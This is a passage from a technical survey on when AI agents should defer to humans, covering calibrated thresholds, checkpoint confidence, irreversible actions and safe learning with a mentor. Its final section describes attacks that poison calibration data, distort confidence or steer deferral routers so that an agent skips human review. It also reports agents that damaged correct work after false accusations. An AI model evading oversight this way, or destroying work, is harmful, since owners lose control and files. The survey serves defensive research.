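*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates whole runs of agents that use software tools. It combines risk scores from each step into one score for the run and calibrates a rule for continuing or intervening. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds more directly in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, by letting the agent finish its tasks. They worked with models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. A small added network estimates how far the robot's next action is from what an expert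 would do, and the robot asks for help when this estimate exceeds a threshold.

Liu and colleagues run every calibration task from start to finish at each of K candidate thresholds and count the failures. They certify a threshold if a robot with exactly the highest acceptable failure rate would have at most a δ/K chance of failing so few times. From the certified thresholds, they pick the one with the fewest requests for help. They have to test each candidate separately because changing the threshold changes where the robot goes next, so a stricter threshold doesn't always lead to more questions. Because they test each one separately, the method works even if the loss doesn't fall steadily as the robot becomes more cautious.

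Suppose a designer has 200 calibration tasks and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 20%. A single threshold passes with up to 30 failures, but if the designer tries 20 thresholds, each one passes only with 24 or fewer.

The tests covered three robot models and four sets of tasks, with another trained policy as the expert. The robots met their targets in 11 of the 12 combinations and came close in the other, with 78.9% success against a target of 80%. Average results for one of the models, π₀-FAST, also show how much the choice of trigger matters:

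| When the robot asked | Success | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| High action entropy | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| High estimated distance from the expert | 72.0% | 49.0% |

People may not want to rely on a threshold even if it is certified. In the hardest set of tasks, the target success rate was only 35% or 40%, and the robots still needed help on a third to two thirds of steps.

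The robots in this study also store the expert's corrections and retrieve them later, which changes how they act. Liu and colleagues therefore draw new calibration tasks after each update and divide δ among the rounds, so that the guarantee holds for all rounds together. The procedure requires restarting every task under every threshold, which is easy in a simulator. The storage agent's designer could do something similar with copies of a disk, but not with the original.

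### Confidence partway through a task

An agent that might hand over to a human mid-task needs a reliable estimate, at that point, of whether the whole task will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) summarises a run by its final, average or lowest confidence, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities of the entire run. A score that needs the complete run can't be used to decide whether to defer partway through.

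Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. At chosen points in each run, the agent states the probability that it will eventually succeed. The researchers sort these statements into bins, such as 60–70%, and calculate

Σ (share of checkpoints in the bin) × |actual success rate − average stated probability|

They tested four agents, two on questions that required searching for information and two on ALFWorld. The last two columns of the table contain the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

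| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Checkpoint error | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in their runs, when the tasks still running tend to be difficult or failing, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints. For the two Qwen agents, averaging over the whole run would partly hide this, because they were underconfident early on. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B with a single correction for all steps reduced its checkpoint error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. An agent that defers when its estimated chance of success drops below, say,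 50% would still continue through many failing runs, so a designer may need a different threshold for each stage of a task.

A low calibration error also doesn't make an estimate useful. On the household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted success much better than the agents' own estimates, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B. Llama's estimates did worse than chance, at 0.293. Recalibration brought Llama's checkpoint error below 0.001 by making its estimate nearly constant, so a threshold on it could hardly separate successful runs from failed ones.

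In the ALFWorld runs, the agents made mistakes early, leaving little time for a warning. In episodes that contained a wrong step, Qwen made its first one 35% of the way through on average, and Llama 20%. Both agents' average confidence in that step was above 0.84, and they completed a tenth or fewer of those tasks.

### Labels about the objective

A threshold controls only the kind of error that the labels record. If a program marks each of the storage agent's deletions as correct once the file is gone, the bound limits failed deletions, but deleting the old file that somebody opens every morning counts as a success. Most agent benchmarks have this limitation because they take the task as given and check whether the agent completed it.

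KnowNo's labels record what the person wanted. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks. The researchers had designed those scenarios and knew the intended answers. For a robot in a home, they expect users to state their true intentions during a period of data collection. The storage agent's designer would need a similar record from the owner:

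- The action that the owner wants for each file. The owner should choose it before seeing the agent's proposal, which might otherwise influence the answer.
- Any other action that the owner would accept. Liang and colleagues collected all the valid options for each task as well as the user's intention, and could therefore count needless questions separately from confident mistakes.
- The cause of each error, so that a misunderstanding of the objective doesn't get mixed up with a failed command.

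If the cause of each error is recorded, the designer can set a separate limit for each kind. Suppose the agent makes three errors in 300 decisions, two because files were locked and one because it pursued the wrong objective. The upper bound on the overall error rate is about 2.6%, and the upper bound on the rate of errors about the objective is about 1.6%.

The calibration set also has to include files on which the candidate objectives disagree. If every old file in the set is unused, as in the training data, the agent can make 300 correct decisions without having to determine which objective its owner has. Even when the set includes files on which the objectives disagree, the error rate on those files can be much higher than the overall bound.

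Good labels don't fix a trigger that ranks files badly. Suppose more than 10% of the calibration files are old files in daily use that the owner wants to keep, and the model gives "keep" a probability of 0.02 for each of them. Their conformal scores are 0.98, so with ε at 10%, the threshold q̂ rises to at least 0.98 and the agent retains every option with a probability of 0.02 or more. It will ask about the old files in daily use, but also about any unused file for which the model gives "keep" a probability of at least 0.02.

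## Rare states and irreversible steps

Correct labels don't help much if the calibration set contains hardly any files on which the candidate objectives disagree. Suppose the objectives disagree on one file in 10,000. An agent that gets every such file wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.01%, far below a limit of 1%. A random calibration set of 10,000 files has a 37% chance of containing none of these files, and the designer needs about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of including at least one.

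To be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 10% of such files wrong, the designer has to see it handle 29 of them without a mistake, and finding that many means labelling about 290,000 files.

### Guarantees for every state

Conformal prediction limits the error rate on average over all decisions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but could fail for every patient under 25. If C(x) is the set of options that the method keeps in state x, and y is the right option, the two kinds of guarantee are:

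average: P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

for every state: P(y ∈ C(x) | x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, a method can provide the stronger guarantee only by giving answers too vague to be useful. If no two inputs are exactly alike, the right answer for one input could differ abruptly from the right answers for all the others, and data from those others can't rule this out. For an agent choosing between "delete" and "keep", a 95% guarantee for every file would require the set to contain each option at least 95% of the time. The set would then contain both options at least 90% of the time, so the agent would ask about at least nine files in ten.

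A compromise is to protect every group that makes up at least a share δ of all decisions. An average guarantee does this if its error limit is αδ or lower, because a group that large with an error rate above α would push the overall rate past the limit. For groups that make up one file in 10,000 and an α of 5%, the overall limit is 0.0005%. Conformal prediction then needs 199,999 calibration files before it can rule out any option. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it must protect every possible group that large.

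The requirement is easier to meet if the designer chooses a limited family of groups in advance, such as groups of similar files. How much easier depends on how complicated the family is. With a deferring agent, someone therefore has to work out which kinds of file might be ambiguous before collecting the calibration data.

### Stricter thresholds and small groups

When an agent hands more decisions to humans, its average accuracy on the rest usually rises, but its accuracy on a small group of cases can fall. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files are old but in daily use. The agent confidently deletes 18 of them by mistake and correctly keeps the other two, with low confidence. A stricter confidence threshold hands over those two, so the agent's accuracy on the files it still decides in this group drops from 10% to zero.

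Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in image and text classifiers. They used five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanied the right label, and looked at the groups where it didn't. On the CelebA face photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more. On three others, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

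One of the datasets consists of chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet. "Find the fluid" and "find the tube" agree on most X-rays, much as "delete old files" and "delete unused files" agree on most files. The classifier does worst on the cases where the two rules disagree, and it is often confident about them because it has learned the wrong rule.

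Jones and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, raising the confidence threshold below which a classifier abstains steadily increases its accuracy on a group if that accuracy starts above 50%, and steadily decreases it if it starts below 50%.

These figures are accuracies among the cases the model still decides. A stricter threshold never adds to the model's own mistakes, and the storage agent wrongly deletes 18 files under either threshold. But the stricter one raises the agent's average accuracy, which could persuade the designer to trust the agent with more.

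### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Stricter thresholds then helped every group, but the training requires knowing each example's group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing classifier using only unlabelled data. Their method can meet its limits on unequal treatment and abstention for any classifier, but the number of remaining mistakes depends on the original classifier's quality.

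A more direct remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange questions in a hierarchy, such as by subject and then by difficulty. They divide the permitted chance of a wrong guarantee among all the groups so that the guarantees hold simultaneously. In their tests, a single threshold exceeded the 10% error limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed moderately. On school science questions, separate thresholds never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with two of the three language models. The separate thresholds also reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points.

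Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples, but even 30 may be too few. With five groups and 95% confidence overall, each group needs 44 error-free examples to certify an error rate below 10%. If a group has no certified threshold, their method uses the threshold of a larger group that contains it. For the storage agent, this would bring back the original problem, because the old files in daily use would get the threshold for files in general. It would be safer for the agent to ask about every file in a group without a certified threshold.

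Designers can also group decisions by type of action. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyses when this helps. Suppose the agent gets 0.4% of file moves and 3% of deletions wrong, its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong within either type, and the error limit is 1%. With separate thresholds, it can make every move alone and hand over every deletion. With a shared threshold, it would hand over moves as well, to bring down the average error rate. The benefit depends on the size of the groups, how far their error rates are from the limit, and how well confidence predicts errors within each group.

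### Building the missing states

Waiting for ambiguous files to turn up is slow, but a designer who knows the candidate objectives can create them. For example, they can copy old, unused files to a test disk and change the last-opened dates. A program can search for others by computing the best action for each file under each objective and keeping the files where those actions differ. If the agent handles 300 such files without making a wrong decision itself, its error rate on files of this kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The agent would have to go through about three million ordinary files to encounter 300 ambiguous ones naturally.

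This bound applies only to files like the constructed ones, which may be easier to recognise than real cases. To combine it with ordinary test results, the designer has to estimate how common each kind of file is. If one real file in 10,000 is ambiguous and the 1% bound also holds for real ambiguous files, mistakes on them add at most one in a million to the overall error rate.

The same approach works in training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many of these states an agent needs. In one of their tasks, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless around 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but about 1% in one with cheese and a dish.

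Methods that replay the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return needed fewer rare levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. Replay can't repeat a level that never appears, but a method that also edits levels succeeded without any such levels at the start, provided its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. In the keys-and-chests task, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results. The agent had rarely done well on the levels that mattered, so the estimates were too low to show how far it was falling short.

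All these methods need a reliable reward for the intended goal in the unusual levels. If the designer doesn't know what the owner would want there, training can reward the agent for asking instead.

Training on many ambiguous states also makes the agent overestimate how common they are. If half the training files are ambiguous but only one in 10,000 real files is, an agent that gives a new file a 90% chance of being ambiguous should give it less than 0.1%. When ambiguous files are this rare, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clear files produces about 100 needless questions for each ambiguous file. At a penalty of 0.5 per question, the detector is worthwhile only if catching that file prevents a loss of more than 50. For a loss of 20, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.4%. A detector that is too noisy to use on every decision may still be worth using on the few that could do lasting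 damage.

### Actions that are hard to undo

To apply stricter limits to irreversible actions, an agent must be able to identify them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent whose developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

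Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how fully they can be undone. R0 covers actions that only read. An action is R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it exactly without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small, acceptable difference after recovery. Sending content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the message later, and so is any action the system doesn't recognise. By default, the system asks before actions in R2, R3 and R4.

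People may not agree on these classes. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft classification and 67 were stricter. Recovery can also cause damage. In tests with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased changes someone else had made in the meantime.

The classes also did not reduce requests for approval. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. An agent could ask less often by asking only when an action is hard to undo and the candidate objectives conflict over it.

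Making the action easier to undo may be better than asking. Suppose the storage agent moves files to a bin that it empties after 30 days. An owner who opens the file every morning might have a 99% chance of noticing a wrong deletion in time, with a loss of only 0.5 for the nuisance. The expected loss from a wrong deletion then falls from 20 to about 0.7, and deleting the file has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.2 for asking. The bin gives much less protection to a tax record that nobody will look for until next year.

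*POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of steps that would reverse an action and shows it to the user before they approve the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. Developers can always reset the agent's beliefs by cutting text from its context, but correcting its objective doesn't restore files it has already deleted.

Blocking destructive actions can help even when the agent's reasoning goes wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of making mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. A gate outside the model blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. The gate cut this over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written instruction to find evidence first cut it to 13.2% and was better at preventing false confessions.

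### Asking now or waiting

An agent that expects to learn more can put off a question, as long as it doesn't do anything irreversible in the meantime. In the storage example, asking about the old file in daily use is worth 0.2 after the penalty. Suppose the agent can first read the project notes for a penalty of 0.05, with a 50% chance of learning what the owner wants. If it learns this, it gets 0.7 on average; otherwise it asks and gets 0.2. Reading first is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.40.

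Now suppose an automatic clean-up has a 5% chance of deleting the file while the agent reads. Since deletion has an expected reward of −5.3, reading first is worth only about 0.11, and the agent should ask immediately. The two options are equally good when the chance of a clean-up is about 3.5%.

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies it to a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through an answer. At step t of T, the small model has an estimate B of the probability that its finished answer will be right. If it considers only handing over now or finishing alone, it should hand over when

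B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the larger model's success rate, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and κ is the cost of each further step. This rule ignores the chance to decide later with more evidence. The full solution works backwards from the last step and compares handing over now with taking one more step and then choosing as well as possible:

V_t(B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B′)]}

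V is the lowest expected cost from that point on, and B′ is the estimate after the next step. Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step, assuming the signals at each step are independent once one knows whether the answer will be right.

In a 40-step simulation, the simple rule started with a threshold of 0.83. The small model's initial chance of success was 0.60, so the system handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. With the full solution, the threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. With this solution, the system handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% under the simple rule.

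Waiting works so well here because an unfinished answer does no harm. When an agent is about to delete a file, the step before the deletion is effectively the last one, so the high final threshold should apply at that step, regardless of how much of the task remains.

Shaikh also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with a 7-billion-parameter one as its helper. On 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% alone and the large one 80.9%. Handing over to the large model during generation solved 74.7% and used about as many tokens overall as the small model alone. Waiting for each full answer before deciding whether to hand over used about 40% more tokens for a similar result. These counts weight tokens from both models equally, although the larger model uses more compute per token. The test also used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show how well the full solution works with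 real models.

Like action confidence, the estimate B would be high when a storage agent is about to delete the old file that is in daily use. In Shaikh's simulation, confident mistakes like this lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the small model's failures looked like successes, and the model handed over less often.

### When clarification comes too late

Early mistakes about the goal are especially hard to repair because so much later work depends on them. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from 84 tasks and giving it back at set points during the work. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing. The results below are for tasks in which agents use software tools, and count a success if at least one of three attempts worked:

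| When the agent got the missing information | Unclear goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the usual number of actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal after 30% of the work got only a quarter of the benefit of knowing it from the start. Gulati and colleagues explain this with an upper limit. If a share C of the actions so far depended on the missing information, an answer can be worth at most 1 − C times its value at the start, because the agent can't undo those actions.

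Some groups in the experiment had as few as five combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means the first or second action. According to the paper's summary, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none for any kind of information, but the code-repair results contradict this. In those tasks, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it.

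The researchers also let three models from late 2025 ask questions whenever they wanted during office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

In HiL-Bench, most gaps became visible only during the work, so an agent can't ask everything before it starts. But it can gather information before it takes an irreversible step. The storage agent could list the files, check when people last opened them and look for conflicts between its candidate objectives, then ask before its first deletion.

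### Learning without a fatal mistake

Most learning algorithms improve by making mistakes, which is unacceptable if a single one can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor instead. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action or lets the mentor choose. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at this step, assuming none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

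μ₁(x₁, a₁) × μ₂(x₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, a_T)

If the payoff, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at a given step, is 0.999 at every step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is only 37%. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice people observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices.

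To learn anything about new inputs, the agent needs some connection between them and old ones. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that copying what the mentor did for a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and L is a constant.

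Even with this assumption, for any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100%. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is one in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 of these mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

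The positive result needs a simpler mentor. The agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class has to be simple enough for an ordinary learner to master when mistakes are harmless. For some classes the inputs can be arbitrary. For others, they must not be too concentrated on a few possibilities. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives each policy in a finite approximation of the class a weight and proposes an action from a policy chosen according to these weights.
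2. It looks at earlier inputs for which it asked because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose the proposed action. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks the mentor.
3. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they make the total regret approach zero. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe an input. With 10 features and a million steps, the agent would ask about 720,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, so the result shows that safe learning is possible but not that it is practical.

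### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it receives the same input sequence as the mentor it is compared to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward and whose actions determine which states they reach. The agent may be unable to return from some of those states, and nobody resets it.

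Without help, such an agent faces what the paper calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Under much earlier theory, an agent that chose Hell would count as successful if it then did as well as possible there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses every action, so a permanent mistake counts against the agent at every later step.

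They show that the previous kind of algorithm also works here without being told the rewards. Its guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function, including ones that represent the chance of moving to a good state. If the agent's expected total loss of safety over T steps is at most ε, its shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1)ε. As ε approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per step. An early, permanent disaster would reduce the reward for most of the run, so its probability must also approach zero.

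The extension assumes that similar states lead to similar outcomes when the agent copies the mentor. It also needs a known class of policies, a full view of the state and a perfect measure of distance. Over T steps with n features, both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps and 10 features, this expression is about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions.

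### When distance catches an unclear objective

Apart from its random questions, the algorithm asks only when an input is far from the relevant earlier ones, whether or not candidate objectives disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's minimum-over-models rule responds directly to disagreement, but it requires a set of models that includes the true one.

An agent that asks the owner when a file is too far from past examples will catch an unclear objective only if that distance is large wherever the possible objectives call for different actions. Suppose 50 features describe each file, each scaled from 0 to 1. An old file still in daily use differs from a file the owner deleted only in recent use, by 1, so the distance between them is 1. An old spreadsheet that is safe to delete differs from the same deleted file by 0.2 in every feature, so its distance is √(50 × 0.04), or about 1.4. If the agent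 asks only when the distance exceeds 1.2, it asks about the spreadsheet and deletes the file in daily use. With a limit of 0.9, it asks about both.

Local generalisation excludes this case unless L is large, so the case doesn't contradict the theory. If copying "delete" from one file to another could be disastrous, the assumption requires the distance measure to place the files far apart. Plaut and colleagues make the same point about medical scans. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the scans has to treat the two spots as very different. Their agent doesn't need to build that description itself, but its distance measure has to reflect it. The CoinRun agent's features, which apparently left out the coin, would not meet this requirement.

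A designer who suspects that recent use matters can give that feature more weight. If differences in recent use count five times as much, the file in daily use is at a distance of 5 and the spreadsheet at about 1.7, so a limit of 2 separates them. The designer can use the candidate objectives to choose which features to weight more heavily, but a feature that matters only to an objective nobody has thought of will keep its old weight.

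## Adversarial states

A designer will find few ambiguous files by chance, but an adversary can create them deliberately. An adversary can also make an ambiguous file look clear, or interfere with the person who should decide.

### What an adversary can change

A *threat model* states what an adversary can change, by how much, and what they know about the agent. A deferring agent offers four main targets:

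| What the adversary changes | Example for the storage agent |
|---|---|
| The input | A file's name, contents or dates |
| The instructions | A document that the agent treats as the owner's wishes |
| The calibration data | The labels, or the choice of files |
| The person's answer | A reply from a stolen account |

The adversary may even be the system's operator. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that an operator can easily inflate a model's uncertainty for chosen inputs or groups of users, covertly denying them service while overall performance stays strong. The proposed remedy is to audit the model's reported confidence.

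An adversary may try to make the agent act when it should defer. Deleting the old file that is in daily use has an expected reward of −5.3, compared with 0.2 for asking, so suppressing the question leaves the owner 5.5 worse off in expectation. An adversary may also try to make the agent defer so often that the person can't keep up. With the waiting times in the earlier queue example, nine pointless questions are enough to make the question about the file not worth asking. Or the adversary may want the decision to reach the wrong person. As calculated earlier, handing it to someone who errs 15% of the time has a negative expected reward even before the penalty for asking.

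An adversary can suppress an agent's questions by changing the calibration data, without modifying the agent. In the earlier conformal example, the highest of nine calibration scores was 0.70, and the agent asked about a file with probabilities of 0.60 for "delete" and 0.35 for "keep". If the adversary swaps the hardest calibration file for an easy one, the highest score drops to 0.45. The agent then keeps only options with a probability of at least 0.55, so it deletes the file without asking.

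### Ruining the confidence but not the accuracy

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an adversary can make an image classifier's confidence unreliable without changing any of its labels. The attack alters each image very slightly so that the classifier becomes less confident in its correct labels and more confident in its wrong ones. If an alteration would change the label, the attack uses a smaller one.

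One network, EfficientNetB0, classified 77.67% of the test images correctly both before and after the attack, so monitoring its accuracy would not have revealed the attack. But its selective risk, the error rate among accepted labels, rose from 0.069 to 0.553 when averaged over all levels of coverage. The worst possible confidence ranking would give about 0.558 at that accuracy. After the attack, almost all of the 20% of labels with the highest confidence were wrong, although no colour value had changed by more than 0.5% of its range.

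Those figures are for an adversary with full access to the network. An adversary who could see only its labels and had to work out the changes on other networks still raised the average selective risk to 0.301. Averaging several networks helped somewhat, and larger ensembles were harder to disrupt. The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain during training. In one version, the error rate among the images it accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

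The attacker needs to know the correct labels, which limits the attack's use on a large scale. An adversary who wants the storage agent to delete one particular file wouldn't have this problem.

Later researchers disagreed about whether *adversarial training* helps. This method trains a network on inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave little protection against their attack. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it does protect uncertainty estimates. They consider adversaries who lower uncertainty to avoid human review or raise it to overload the reviewers, and who don't need to know the correct labels. They measure the range of uncertainty values an adversary can produce for each image, and argue that adversarial training narrows it.

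Both could be right, because a narrower range doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose an ordinary model gives a right decision an uncertainty of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.80, and an adversary can shift each by 0.30. Even in the worst case, the right decision has the lower uncertainty, 0.40 against 0.50. An adversarially trained model might start with 0.60 and 0.65 and allow shifts of only 0.05, but those shifts can reverse the order, to 0.65 and 0.60.

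*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six adversarial training methods under the same conditions and found that greater accuracy under attack often came with a worse ranking. In one set of tests, one method, IKL-AT, labelled 55.4% of attacked images correctly and another, TRADES-AWP, 52.4%. But at a selective risk of 5%, IKL-AT could decide only 23% of attacked images on its own, compared with 26% for TRADES-AWP. With the same accuracy and a perfect ranking, IKL-AT could have decided 58%.

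The proposed method, EV-AT, trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each label, and these amounts determine both the predicted label and the confidence. During training, EV-AT searches for the small change to each image that distorts this evidence most, and penalizes that distortion. Compared with TRADES-AWP, it raised the average accuracy over clean and attacked images from 70.3% to 71.8%, and reduced a measure of accepted mistakes, averaged over all thresholds, from 7.68 to 6.52. However, the main test attack is designed to change the label. An adversary who targeted the confidence ranking directly, as Galil and El-Yaniv did, might do more damage.

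### Learning to defer under attack

A small change to the input of a system that learns to defer can also alter who makes the decision. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies a router that sends each input to a fixed model or to one of several experts. In its threat model, the adversary can change the input within a small distance γ, which affects the router but not the answers of the model or the experts. The adversary may want to cause as much loss as possible, or to send the input to a chosen expert. For example, a dishonest expert who earns a fee per question could share the extra income with the adversary.

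The researchers define a worst-case loss that depends on whether any allowed change can alter the router's choice. Suppose the expected loss is 0.05 if the owner decides, 0.20 if the agent decides and 0.60 if a new colleague does, and the router picks the owner. If no allowed change alters this choice, the worst-case loss is 0.05. If some change does, the worst-case loss is the sum of all three losses, 0.85, even if the adversary can only divert the file to the agent, where the real loss is 0.20. A router that always picks the agent has a worst-case loss of 0.20, so training favours it over the router that usually picks the owner. This may partly explain why robust routers do worse when nobody is attacking them.

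Like the ordinary deferral loss, this one needs a smooth surrogate for training. The algorithm, SARD, uses:

Σ_j τ_j [Φ(r(x)/ρ, j) + ν max_x′ ‖Δ_j(x′) − Δ_j(x)‖]

Here r(x) contains the router's scores, Φ is an ordinary classification loss, and τ_j is the total loss of all options other than j. If the other options are bad, τ_j is large and training pushes the router towards j. Δ_j lists the gaps between option j's score and the other options' scores, and x′ is any input within distance γ of x. The second term penalises the router if a small change to x could shift these gaps a lot. The designer uses ρ and ν to balance ordinary performance against robustness.

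Training has to search for a damaging x′ for every option. With four options and ten search steps for each, one pass through the data takes 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that a closely related loss is consistent with respect to the worst-case loss. The lowest achievable worst-case loss may still be high, so the theorem doesn't limit the harm from an attack. The theorem also averages over inputs drawn at random before the adversary alters them.

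*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a single network that both answers and decides when to defer, so one change to the input can corrupt both the answer and the choice of decider. Its worst-case loss adds up only the options that the adversary can reach. In the example above, this loss would be 0.25, which is closer to the real worst case of 0.20 but still above it. The consistency guarantee applies to this larger loss.

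The table gives accuracy on three image datasets. In the last column, the adversary steers the two-stage system towards a weak expert and the one-stage system towards a randomly chosen label or expert.

| System | No attack | Attack to cause errors | Attack towards a chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, CIFAR-100, ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Two-stage, CIFAR-100, robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
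| One-stage, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
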